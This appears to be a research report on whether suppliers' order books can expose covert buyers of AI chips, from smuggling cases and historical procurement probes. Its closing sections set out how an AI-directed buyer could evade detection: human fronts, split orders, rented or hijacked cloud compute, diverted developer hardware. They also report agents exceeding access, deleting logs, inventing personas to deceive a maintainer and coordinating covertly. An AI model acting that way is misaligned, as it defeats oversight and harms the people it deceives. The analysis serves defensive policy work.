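Sophgo didn't look like an obvious front. It is an affiliate of Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and it designed its own AI chips, so an order for an AI chip suited its business. The quantity should have attracted more attention, because it was large for a designer whose products few people had seen in use. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance with Sastry, later estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips of this design. Other estimates are closer to 2 million.

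The match came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened up a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo that month. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) put Sophgo on the list in January 2025, in a batch of 14 Chinese and two Singaporean entities.

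TSMC acted within weeks of finding out, and the government followed within three months. Finding out took longer, and TechInsights could do it only because Huawei had put the chips into a product that an outsider could obtain. If Huawei had kept every processor in its own buildings, the orders might have continued.

### Chip plants under other names

Suppliers of chipmaking machines did notice a hidden buyer. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the US Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include large American toolmakers. The association said Huawei was building a secret network of chip factories under other companies' names. It believed Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion of government support.

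Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but the listing didn't automatically cover a factory operating under a different name. The association was worried about this loophole.

Conditions here were close to the best possible for using suppliers' order books to expose a hidden buildup. A chip factory needs hundreds of machines from a few makers, whose engineers install many of them and return to service them, so several suppliers deal with the same unusual new customer. The owners were also not very well hidden. One of the plants, Pengxinwei, was near Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and a former Huawei executive ran it.

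The suppliers could also take their suspicions to an industry association, which can combine what its members know and tell a government without any one company having to accuse its own customer. American toolmakers may have had a commercial motive as well, since foreign rivals could keep selling to these plants if the Americans alone became suspicious.

Even so, the government was slow to act. BIS had listed Pengxinwei in December 2022, before the association's warning became public, but it did not list three other plants with alleged links to Huawei until December 2024, 16 months after the warning. During those months the plants could still buy many kinds of machine without a licence, even though suppliers had noticed a pattern and somebody had told the government.

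### Smaller buyers

A salesperson who looked up some of the smaller buyers might have wondered why they wanted AI chips. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought chips bound for China and had never completed a real-estate deal. Epoch AI's list of cases attributes 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the company. Grunewald and Fist mention a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia.

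Hao Global used a more ordinary disguise. Its owner admitted in his plea agreement that he had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. About 1,800 reached China, according to Epoch AI's reading of the plea deal. Lenovo says the buyer falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances about compliance. It also called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale". The imaginary company could buy chips for a site in Texas the same way.

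In Singapore, two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to prosecutors. The average purchase was 22 servers, or roughly 180 chips if each server held eight. Even the total would be a tiny share of Nvidia's sales. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in the case. In March 2025, after the first arrests, the country's home affairs minister said he still didn't know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone somewhere else, as Fortune (2025) reported.

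The smallest shipments are almost impossible to pick out by size. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 each. At $34,000 per chip, the average shipment held about eight chips, or one server.

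Some orders attracted attention and went ahead anyway. Nvidia once inspected a site to make sure that expensive equipment, 2,400 H100s, had been installed properly. The chips came from a smuggler who called himself William and was supplying a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI includes this case but leaves out smuggling attempts that it knows failed.

Police and customs officers have stopped some chips in time, but the quantities are small. The Justice Department described two disrupted attempts in 2026, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 H200s, according to Fortune (2026).

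### How much does nobody notice?

These cases make detection look better than it is, because they include only buyers whom somebody caught or at least suspected. A company that bought 40,000 chips through a front and never attracted any interest would be missing from them.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, including those nobody had noticed. Its median estimate, published in April 2026, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's computing power. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

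The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from known cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this to allow for allegations that are false and chips that never reached China, and then scales it up for cases that nobody detected:

smuggled total = (alleged total × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose half of the alleged total, or 141,000 chips, really got there. If investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is about 176,000. If they detect 25 percent, it is 564,000, and if they detect 10 percent, it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's first method runs a more careful version of this calculation thousands of times with different inputs, and its median estimate is 530,000.

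The second method multiplies a guess at the number of sellers of smuggled chips inside China by a guess at how many chips each one sells in a year, then adds something for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000. The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that they were very likely to overlap anyway. The second method also relies heavily on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist, so its agreement with their estimates shouldn't count for much.

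The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that these crimes are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. This is a sensible way to choose a number without data, but it is still a judgement. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for the rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

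The 25 percent rate refers to computing power, not to a buyer's chance of getting caught. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, or 89 percent. Buyers of a few hundred chips may escape detection far more often. Neither of the two big cases has been proved in court, and if Megaspeed's missing chips really are in warehouses, the alleged total falls by about 40 percent.

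Detection in this sense also includes discovering a shipment after the chips are already in use. Epoch AI expects the detection rate to be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, partly because catching a repeat offender reveals what that person shipped before. This helps prosecutors but comes too late to keep the earlier chips from being used.

Even specialists have been surprised by how much smuggling there seems to be. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought that a concerted effort had a 50 percent chance of smuggling more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. They later estimated that around 140,000 were smuggled that year, about eleven times as many.

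### How long it took

The delays in the table are probably shorter than average, because the table excludes buyers who haven't been caught yet. Some starting dates are approximate, and several cases rest on allegations.

| Buyer | First known purchases | Who raised the alarm | What stopped, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Summer 2024 | The Commerce Department, in 2024 | Nvidia's sales in June 2025, though more chips arrived that November; US listing in November 2026 | About 1 year to Nvidia's ban, and nearly 2.5 years to the listing |
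| OBON, as reported | 2024 | BIS, which held shipments well before the indictment | Later Supermicro shipments; charges in March 2026 | Between 1 and just over 2 years to the charges |
| Sophgo | Date unclear | TechInsights, in October 2024 | TSMC's production for Sophgo, in October 2024; US listing in January 2025 | Unknown before discovery, then about 3 months to the listing |
| Huawei-linked chip plants | By 2022 | The US industry association, in August 2023 | Licence-free sales of American tools, in December 2022 for one plant and December 2024 for three others | 16 months from the public warning to the later listings |
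| Aperia's customers | May 2024 | Singapore's authorities, by early March 2025 | Purchases ended in February 2025 | About 9 months |

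## Has watching suppliers exposed secret buyers in other fields?

Governments were trying to catch secret buyers through their suppliers long before AI chip smuggling began. The best-known cases involve weapons programmes that needed unusual parts from a few specialised firms. Like the chip cases, they include only buyers whom somebody noticed. But investigators and researchers have also posed as suspicious customers and counted how many sellers accepted them. Nobody seems to have run such a test on sellers of accelerators or turbines.

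### Parts for centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed. A plant needs thousands of centrifuges, which means buying strong steel tubes, vacuum valves and inverters (devices that control motor speed). In the 1970s only a few companies, mostly in Western Europe, made good enough parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned who they were while working for a Dutch firm that helped develop Europe's centrifuges. He went home at the end of 1975, and Pakistan began ordering from many of the same companies.

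Some sales went ahead after the seller's government had heard about them. A Swiss valve maker asked the authorities about a sale, and they told it to go ahead because export controls didn't cover individual valves. The Dutch government asked a company not to deliver an order of more than 6,000 steel tubes to Pakistan, but it had no legal power to stop the sale, and the company delivered them.

Emerson Electric's British business sold the inverters in 1978, supposedly for a textile mill. The story was plausible because textile machinery does use inverters. A German businessman who had lost out on further Pakistani orders knew it was false, and the information reached Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, who asked about the sale in Parliament that July. Later that year the government brought these inverters under export control, which stopped a second order, but the first had already shipped.

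The alarm therefore came from a rival. Rivals know the product and, unlike the seller, lose nothing by reporting a sale. This slightly supports the idea of watching order books, because firms in a small industry hear about each other's customers. But a turbine maker with seven years of orders to fill has less reason to resent losing a sale.

Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian company called SCOPE made thousands of parts for Libya and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence agencies had sources inside Khan's network, so they didn't need a supplier to alert them. They arranged for a ship carrying the parts to divert to Italy in October 2003.

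In 1988 a London trading firm asked CSI Technologies, a Californian manufacturer, for capacitors suitable for detonating a nuclear weapon. CSI's president recognised what they could be for and told the US government. A customs agent then posed as a CSI employee for about a year and a half, until British officers arrested the buyers in March 1990 as the capacitors were on their way to Iraq. Iraq never got the parts, though an English court later quashed the convictions.

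### The supergun

While that operation was under way, British steelmakers were making parts of an enormous gun for Iraq. Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, had planned a barrel about 150 metres long with a bore of one metre. Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers took orders for steel tubes that the buyers described as petrochemical pipes.

Both companies contacted officials in 1988. Sheffield Forgemasters asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed an export licence, and the department said it didn't. Walter Somers was suspicious enough to approach a Conservative MP, Sir Hal Miller. Miller later told the House of Commons that he had spoken to the trade department, the Ministry of Defence and a third agency. He said the company had offered either to withdraw from the contract or to carry on so that officials could trace the tubes.

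A supplier could hardly have offered more. Yet by the time customs officers seized tubes at Teesport docks in April 1990, 44 of the 52 tubes for the largest guns had left the country. The trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told the Commons that the government had only recently become aware of the project in general terms. Prosecutors charged two men but dropped the case that November.

The licensing officials had addressed only whether pipes like these needed a licence. Someone had to connect that enquiry with Miller's warning and whatever the intelligence agencies knew about Bull, and apparently nobody did until most of the gun was in Iraq.

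Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned toolmaker in Coventry, sold Iraq lathes that could make artillery shells. The British government knew about the sales because two of the company's managers were informants for British intelligence and an employee wrote to warn the foreign secretary. Ministers still allowed the exports, partly because stopping them might have exposed a source. An agency that learns about a secret buyer may prefer to keep watching rather than stop the sales, which is risky if the buyer can use the goods as soon as they arrive.

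### What companies tell the atomic agency

After Khan's network came to light in 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a unit to study nuclear trade and began asking governments to put it in touch with companies that make sensitive equipment. These companies can report suspicious enquiries to the agency, even ones that don't lead to a sale. Such enquiries wouldn't appear in an order book, but they might reveal what a secret programme was short of. The agency can compare enquiries from several countries with what the buyer's government has told its inspectors.

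Companies take part voluntarily, and the agency needs their governments' help to reach them. Some had already become more careful on their own. In the early 1990s, Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment whose products had ended up in Iraq's nuclear programme, adopted a policy of refusing doubtful sales even when they were legal.

Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works, because the agency keeps what companies send confidential and publishes very little about the results. No company's tip is publicly known to have been the first sign of a secret nuclear programme. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before the arrangement existed. Intelligence agencies found Syria's suspected reactor after the arrangement began.

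Baker notes that inspectors look for undeclared sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information. Under an older system that concentrated on declared sites, they repeatedly missed secret ones. Although companies' enquiries have produced no famous success, they may still help inspectors confirm a suspicion or decide where to look.

### An invented company goes shopping

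From May 2008 to June 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested manufacturers and distributors by approaching them on behalf of a fake company. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes twelve cases. The investigators bought ten items, for about $14,300 in total, and borrowed another. They didn't buy the twelfth, an oscilloscope costing over $7,500, but the distributor confirmed they could have bought it without any verification.

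The purchases included an accelerometer suitable for smart bombs, a gyro chip used to guide missiles and a second-hand engine computer from an F-16 fighter. A distributor lent the invented company a pair of military radios for demonstrations and offered the investigator a job selling them.

One of the purchases was a triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch that has medical uses but can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2005 a court sentenced a man to three years in prison for illegally exporting goods that included spark gaps bound for Pakistan, which he had falsely described as medical. In 2009 GAO bought a spark gap for $735 and obtained a quote for up to 100 more. The maker, which foreign buyers had targeted before, asked new customers to fill in a form about the end use but didn't question the answers.

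Several other sellers also made checks. The supplier of the engine computer searched public records for the invented buyer and found nothing suspicious. A seller of body armour noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed, so it called the credit card company to confirm the card was valid. That call protected the seller from fraud but revealed nothing about the buyer's purpose.

The sellers mostly hadn't broken any rules because, as Kutz explained, export law barely covers domestic sales. A sale of chips for the imaginary company's site in Texas would also be domestic. One manufacturer said he had seen none of the Commerce Department's red flags in the transaction, and Kutz agreed.

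These cases don't give a failure rate, because GAO chose its targets instead of sampling sellers at random. The purchases were also small, and a salesperson will ask far more about a $1.4 billion order than a $735 one, at least to make sure of getting paid. The test is better evidence of what sellers do when the law leaves the checking to them. Several quoted prices for larger quantities without asking any more questions.

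### Licences for radioactive material

A seller of radioactive material has an easier job in principle, because it only has to check whether a buyer has a licence, not judge whether the buyer seems honest. Hospitals use this material to treat cancer and factories use it to find flaws in welds, but a terrorist could put it in a dirty bomb, which spreads it with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 39 states issue the licences and rank quantities of the material from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5.

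GAO has tested this system repeatedly. In 2007 the NRC licensed a company that GAO had invented. Investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and GAO reported that two suppliers accepted it and committed to ship. In a later test with three invented companies, the controls stopped two, but GAO obtained a licence for the third. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that the two suppliers involved were ready to deliver.

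In the latest test, investigators forged licences instead of getting them from the regulator. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two vendors each shipped a Category 3 quantity of radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that a third order failed because somebody identified the licence as fraudulent.

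Category 3 is the largest quantity a seller can supply with only a paper licence as proof. For the larger quantities in Categories 1 and 2, the seller must first confirm with the regulator, or through its online system, that the buyer may have the material. Sellers do this for about 11,000 transfers a year. If a licensing official or inspector suspects that an applicant isn't genuine, two NRC offices must be told, and they may refer the case to the FBI.

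The investigators didn't try to buy a Category 1 or 2 quantity, so they didn't test the stronger controls on those purchases. NRC says this was because GAO agrees that those controls work. Several Category 3 purchases can add up to a more dangerous Category 2 quantity, so the sellers who failed the test could together have supplied one. In September 2024 GAO was still asking Congress to consider requiring stronger checks and central tracking for Category 3.

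### Fragments of a dangerous virus

Companies that make DNA to order can often recognise a dangerous request from the product itself, by using free software to compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. A server maker has no equivalent check, because the accelerators are the same whoever orders them.

For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the knowledge of law enforcement. US law restricts who may possess the intact viral DNA but doesn't restrict the fragments. Thirty-six companies shipped them. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked because it had detected the toxin ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment.

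The researchers then tested eight American companies again, several weeks after the police were due to speak to them. All eight shipped the sequences, which were undisguised this time. None verified who the buyer was or reported the order.

Several members of the industry's voluntary screening consortium told the researchers that they had detected the sequences in the first round and shipped them anyway, because the fragments were legal and individually harmless. They said they would lose customers to less careful firms if they held up such orders. They also could not tell what the same buyer was ordering from other firms.

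*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the consortium called the study misleading, saying the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Edison and colleagues, however, describe a customer with a pseudonym, no publications in molecular biology and the address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. If the sellers knew about the university connection, shipping was more defensible. But the eight companies in the second test weren't members of the consortium, so its defence of its members' screening doesn't apply to them.

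A separate, informal purchase by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, had a similar result. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that the think tank had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to its shared office without being asked any questions.

Sellers who want to be careful also have "no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate", as Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee. The law seems to make a difference where it applies. Edison and colleagues found that after France publicised rules in 2024 covering some longer fragments, sellers with French customers began using screening tools they had previously declined, even when they were free.

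### How easy is it to buy a company?

A covert buyer might also need a front company, and many firms will set one up for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. International rules require that someone be able to trace such a company to its real owner, so in practice the firm forming it has to ask for proof of identity.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* tested whether firms that set up shell companies ask customers for identification. The researchers sent 7,466 enquiries from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the consultants' profiles, so that some looked ordinary and others showed obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none.

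About half of the enquiries outside the main American sample got no reply. Even if those count as refusals, 8.4 percent of enquiries produced an offer with no identification required. A buyer would therefore have to approach about 12 firms on average (1 ÷ 0.084 = 11.9) to get an untraceable company.

The number hardly changed when the customer looked corrupt, going from 11.5 firms for an ordinary consultant to 11.3 for one who worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption. It rose to 18.5 for a customer with apparent links to terrorist financing, so firms did react to a sufficiently alarming story. Even then, one firm offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

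The vast majority of the firms that didn't reply also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent them later, so silence wasn't usually a sign of suspicion. A few of the firms that refused threatened to go to the police, but most refusals would only have led a real criminal to try the next firm.

Firms in tax havens asked for identification much more often than firms in rich countries. A buyer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that didn't ask, compared with about 8 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In several countries that regulate these firms, nearly all of them asked. This suggests that asking for identification isn't too difficult, and that firms do it when a regulator makes them.

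A second round in 2020 and 2021 showed no improvement. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 10 percent of enquiries led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent by their count of the first round. They call the comparison tentative because the researchers had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. In the meantime, several governments had created public registers of company owners without checking the entries, and the British register listed one owner as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

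A buyer can shop around less easily among three turbine makers than among 3,773 sellers, even when the makers report nothing. Concentration hinders accelerator buyers less, because they can also buy from server makers and resellers.

### When a supplier's report worked

CSI's report worked because the capacitors had few innocent uses, the president knew what they were for, and he could call an office that acted on his warning. Most of the other cases lacked at least one of these conditions. Walter Somers knew enough to worry, but steel tubes have plenty of innocent uses, and the officials who heard the warning didn't stop the exports. The careful DNA sellers recognised what they were selling, but no office could tell them whether the buyer should have it. The sellers in GAO's 2009 test often knew that their goods were sensitive, but didn't think a domestic sale was worth reporting.

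The table compares the four goods that matter for a hidden buildup.

| Good | Few innocent uses? | Do the seller's staff know what it is for? | Is there an office to call? | Has the office acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes, only advanced chipmaking by a handful of companies | Yes, ASML's engineers work inside the factory | Yes, the Dutch licensing authorities | Yes, they let the licence for a Chinese customer lapse before delivery |
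| Accelerators | No | In general, but often not for the final user | BIS, for suspected export violations | Yes, but often after most of the chips had shipped |
| Large turbines | No | They know it makes electricity, but not always for whom | None for this purpose | No known case |
| Large transformers | No | Often only that a utility wants it | None for this purpose | No known case |

Only EUV machines meet the requirement of having few innocent uses. Thousands of legitimate organisations want accelerators, and turbines and transformers supply power to whole cities, so a supplier of any of these three can't infer much from a buyer's interest.

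The size of an order doesn't solve this problem. A small clinic needs only a few spark gaps, so an order for 100 would be strange. But an order for 40,000 accelerators is strange only if the buyer has no plausible data center, and the imaginary company has one. A salesperson at a server maker can understand that the chips will train and run AI models, but honest customers want them for the same purpose.

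Having an office to call doesn't help much either if the suspicion is outside its job. BIS wants tips about chips that may be going to China. A salesperson who suspected that an AI system was secretly behind an order would have trouble explaining to any office what crime the customer had committed.

Radioactive material is an exception to the first condition. It has many innocent uses, and the NRC counts about 20,000 paper licences for it. But sellers of larger quantities have to check every buyer with the regulator, whether or not the buyer seems suspicious. An American server maker couldn't do the same for the site in Texas, because nobody there needs a licence to own accelerators.

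## How would a buyer directed by an AI differ from a smuggler?

Smugglers often get caught because their goods are missing from where they should be or turn up somewhere else. Nvidia counted fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than customs records showed arriving, Gigabyte traced a rack found in Shanghai, and TechInsights found Sophgo's chip inside a Huawei processor. An AI system gathering computing power for its own use doesn't need to move the chips after delivery. It could run them openly in the building named on the order.

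### The signs that present checks look for

The table compares two kinds of smuggler with the imaginary company that wants 40,000 accelerators. In this comparison, the company's American owner is a willing ally of an AI system and the site is in Texas.

| Sign | State-backed smuggler | Smuggler working for profit | AI-directed buyer in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A parent or sponsor in a restricted country | Any, but the final customer is in a restricted country | American |
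| Listed owners | Possible, behind a new company | Unlikely until officials list the company | None, unless officials already know the ally |
| Border crossing | Yes, unless the sponsor rents the chips abroad | Yes | None |
| Resale | Sometimes, to the sponsor | Yes, since that is where the profit comes from | None |
| Source of funds | A government or a large company | The final customer, or money borrowed against the sale | Investors, a profitable business or crime |

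Smugglers usually have to lie about at least one of these things, and investigators can check their claims. According to Lenovo, Hao Global's owner falsified his identity and paperwork. The imaginary company's owner can use his own passport and tell the truth about the site, the shareholders and what the chips will do. He conceals only that an AI system makes his decisions, and he doesn't have to disclose that on any form.

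Smuggling also needs accomplices who know they are breaking the law. Any of them can talk to prosecutors, as Willy Sun agreed to do in the Supermicro case. An AI-directed company might have 200 employees who all believe they work for an ordinary start-up. Even the owner might think the AI system is only an unusually good adviser.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Under these rules, a firm would find out who operates an agent, which legal person ultimately stands behind it, and how someone can revoke its authority. These checks would help if a buyer admitted that an agent was placing the order, but a covert buyer would send a human instead, so the seller would have no reason to run them. Signs of AI in the paperwork wouldn't reveal much either, because honest companies also use AI to write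 emails and compare suppliers.

### What the buyer would still need

An AI system can't open a bank account in its own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that agents have no identity as natural persons and so have significant difficulty using traditional banks. A person has to sign the contracts and answer the bank's questions, so an AI-directed buyer needs at least one human ally or dupe before it can place a $1.4 billion order.

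A buyer directed by an AI needs many more people once the equipment arrives. Forty thousand accelerators fill 5,000 servers of eight chips each, and electricians, builders and technicians have to install them. Faults in the chips and their memory alone could interrupt a large training run about ten times a day, so some of the technicians would have to stay. They could notice odd instructions or an owner who never seems to decide anything himself. But they would have no particular reason to know what the servers were computing, and secretive owners are not unusual in this industry.

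Neighbours, permit officials and satellites could see the site and its power supply. That is a serious problem for someone hiding a data center, but this company says it runs one.

An AI-directed buyer's funding is harder to explain than a smuggler's. A smuggler's customer pays for the chips, but an AI-directed buyer has to find $1.4 billion before it has the hardware that could earn it. Crime is one possible source. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a test in which the agent used the stolen cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees. Getting a bank to accept more than a billion dollars of stolen money would be much harder than paying a small fee this way.

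Money from honest earnings or investors would leave a much better paper trail. Investors would examine the business, but they might approve of it if an AI system with human-level skills had built a good product.

The business also has to make sense after the purchase. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, 40,000 accelerators could earn about $700 million a year. But the AI couldn't use the chips while customers were renting them, so a convincing rental business would use up the computing power it was supposed to provide. If the company kept the chips for itself, its lenders and investors might ask why it earned so little from them.

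The buyer could answer that it was developing its own AI models. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. But its investors knew who Sutskever was, and an unknown founder would find it much harder to raise that much for a company with nothing to sell.

### Would it need to place a large order?

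All this assumes that the AI system would buy a large amount of equipment in one company's name. The main objection to relying on order books is that the system could get computing power in other ways.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made a version of this argument in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It imagined AI agents outside anyone's control that make money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, and it found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. METR said agents might find it harder to buy chips because they aren't legal entities, but it doubted that basic identity checks would stop them. They could also use consumer graphics cards, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

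In its post, METR was reasoning about a possible future, not reporting an experiment. It expected the agents to spread across many small, hidden clusters. An agent following that plan would never place orders with a turbine maker as an unknown new customer.

**Renting computing power.** Nvidia and the server makers would see no change in orders, because the cloud company would buy the chips whether or not an AI later rented some of them. The cloud company might notice a large tenant. At $2 an hour each, 40,000 accelerators would cost about $58 million a month, enough to make the tenant an important customer for most neoclouds. The company would be much less likely to notice a tenant renting 40 accelerators for about $58,000 a month.

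The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills this would take. Its tasks include passing financial services' know-your-customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the institute's 20 replication tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

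Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the steps a seller might see, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. But the tests are simplified, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously. These results are more than a year old, and models have improved since, so the success rates are probably higher now.

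An AI system might also break into rented computers instead of paying for them, which would create no order for a supplier to examine. Sutskever has warned that the next time agents go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies", according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* Some neoclouds may be easy targets. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 providers that found quite a few simple weaknesses.

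**Buying in small amounts.** If forty companies each bought 1,000 accelerators, each would spend about $34 million and need about 2 megawatts of power. Their suppliers would see forty unremarkable new customers. Each order would be less than a third the size of the $120 million order that once led Nvidia to inspect a site.

This route needs forty companies with their own bank accounts, buildings and staff, so there are more chances for something to go wrong. As an illustration, suppose each company independently has a 2 percent chance of being exposed each year. The chance of at least one exposure in the first year is then 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. Investigators who exposed one company wouldn't necessarily find the other 39, but a shared lawyer or source of money could lead them to the rest.

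Scattered sites also limit what the AI system can do. They can run separate copies of a model, but training a successor works much better when the chips are close together and can exchange data quickly. Even running one copy may take more than one server. A model whose parameters filled 5 terabytes would need the memory of 63 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would still cost only about $2 million, far too little for Nvidia to notice.

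If an AI acted through an established company, a supplier would see a familiar customer ordering somewhat more than usual. For example, if Amazon's cloud business installs 250,000 Nvidia chips a quarter, another 40,000 would be a 16 percent increase for one quarter, and Nvidia would probably welcome the extra sales.

The customer's own staff are more likely to object than a smuggler's. Finance managers want to know why they are paying for the chips, and engineers want to use them. An AI system that helped plan purchases could exaggerate how many chips the company needed, but it would then have to keep the extra ones from staff who wanted them for their own projects.

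A minor case shows how an agent can misuse a real customer's account. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that an Australian man, Andrew Bird, asked his agent to book gym classes and later asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and, without being asked, removed the person at the top of the list. A KYC check on Bird would have found a real person who wanted to attend the classes.

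If an AI used hardware its developer already owned, suppliers would see no sign of it, because the chips would have arrived long ago for a legitimate purpose. The developer would have to notice that some of them were doing unauthorized work. If it owned a million accelerators, the imaginary company's 40,000 would amount to 4 percent of the total.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers at a lab associated with Alibaba, used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Nobody had told it to, and its task didn't require it. The researchers, who published their findings on December 31, 2025, saw this as a side effect of training rather than a deliberate choice. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the suspicious network traffic.

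METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' security. It expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could remove private information from the report, but METR stands by its conclusions.

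This is probably the easiest way to begin for an AI system already inside a developer. The chips are there, the developer pays for the electricity, and the system doesn't need a front company. But the developer can switch the chips off, which is why Karnofsky expects such systems to seek a headquarters of their own.

### What agents did in 2026

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system secretly buying equipment on a large scale, and the unauthorised spending that has come to light is tiny by comparison. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent assigned to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five oversized cloud servers and ran up a $6,531 bill in a day. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI coding agent started 826 unauthorised tasks, used an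 estimated $78,000 of computing and deleted most of its logs.

Both stories come from a small news site and lack independent confirmation. Even if they are accurate, $78,000 would buy only two accelerators, and the imaginary company's order is about 17,000 times larger. Both agents also used accounts that people had given them, so they didn't have to pass as new customers.

Better-documented incidents show agents doing some of what a covert buyer would have to do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that AISI ran 122 times on several models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent invented several people and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

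The maintainer still refused the code. This agent couldn't keep up a false story with a volunteer for a few days, and a covert buyer would have to keep one up for years with banks, builders and suppliers. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and a human ally with a real passport would make most of the invented people unnecessary.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another hacking test. Along the way, one of them worked out how to run its own code on an outside cloud platform, according to Mixnews' *Агенты OpenAI без команды научились договариваться* (2026). The agents gained access by breaking in, so no salesperson could question them.

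They had also been coordinating inside OpenAI's systems. According to Nanos and colleagues, agents began using a software store as a message board on 12 May, and OpenAI didn't find and clear it until 4 July. Agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. The messages went unnoticed for more than seven weeks, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on developers to spot misuse of their own hardware, though messages are easier to hide than thousands of busy chips.

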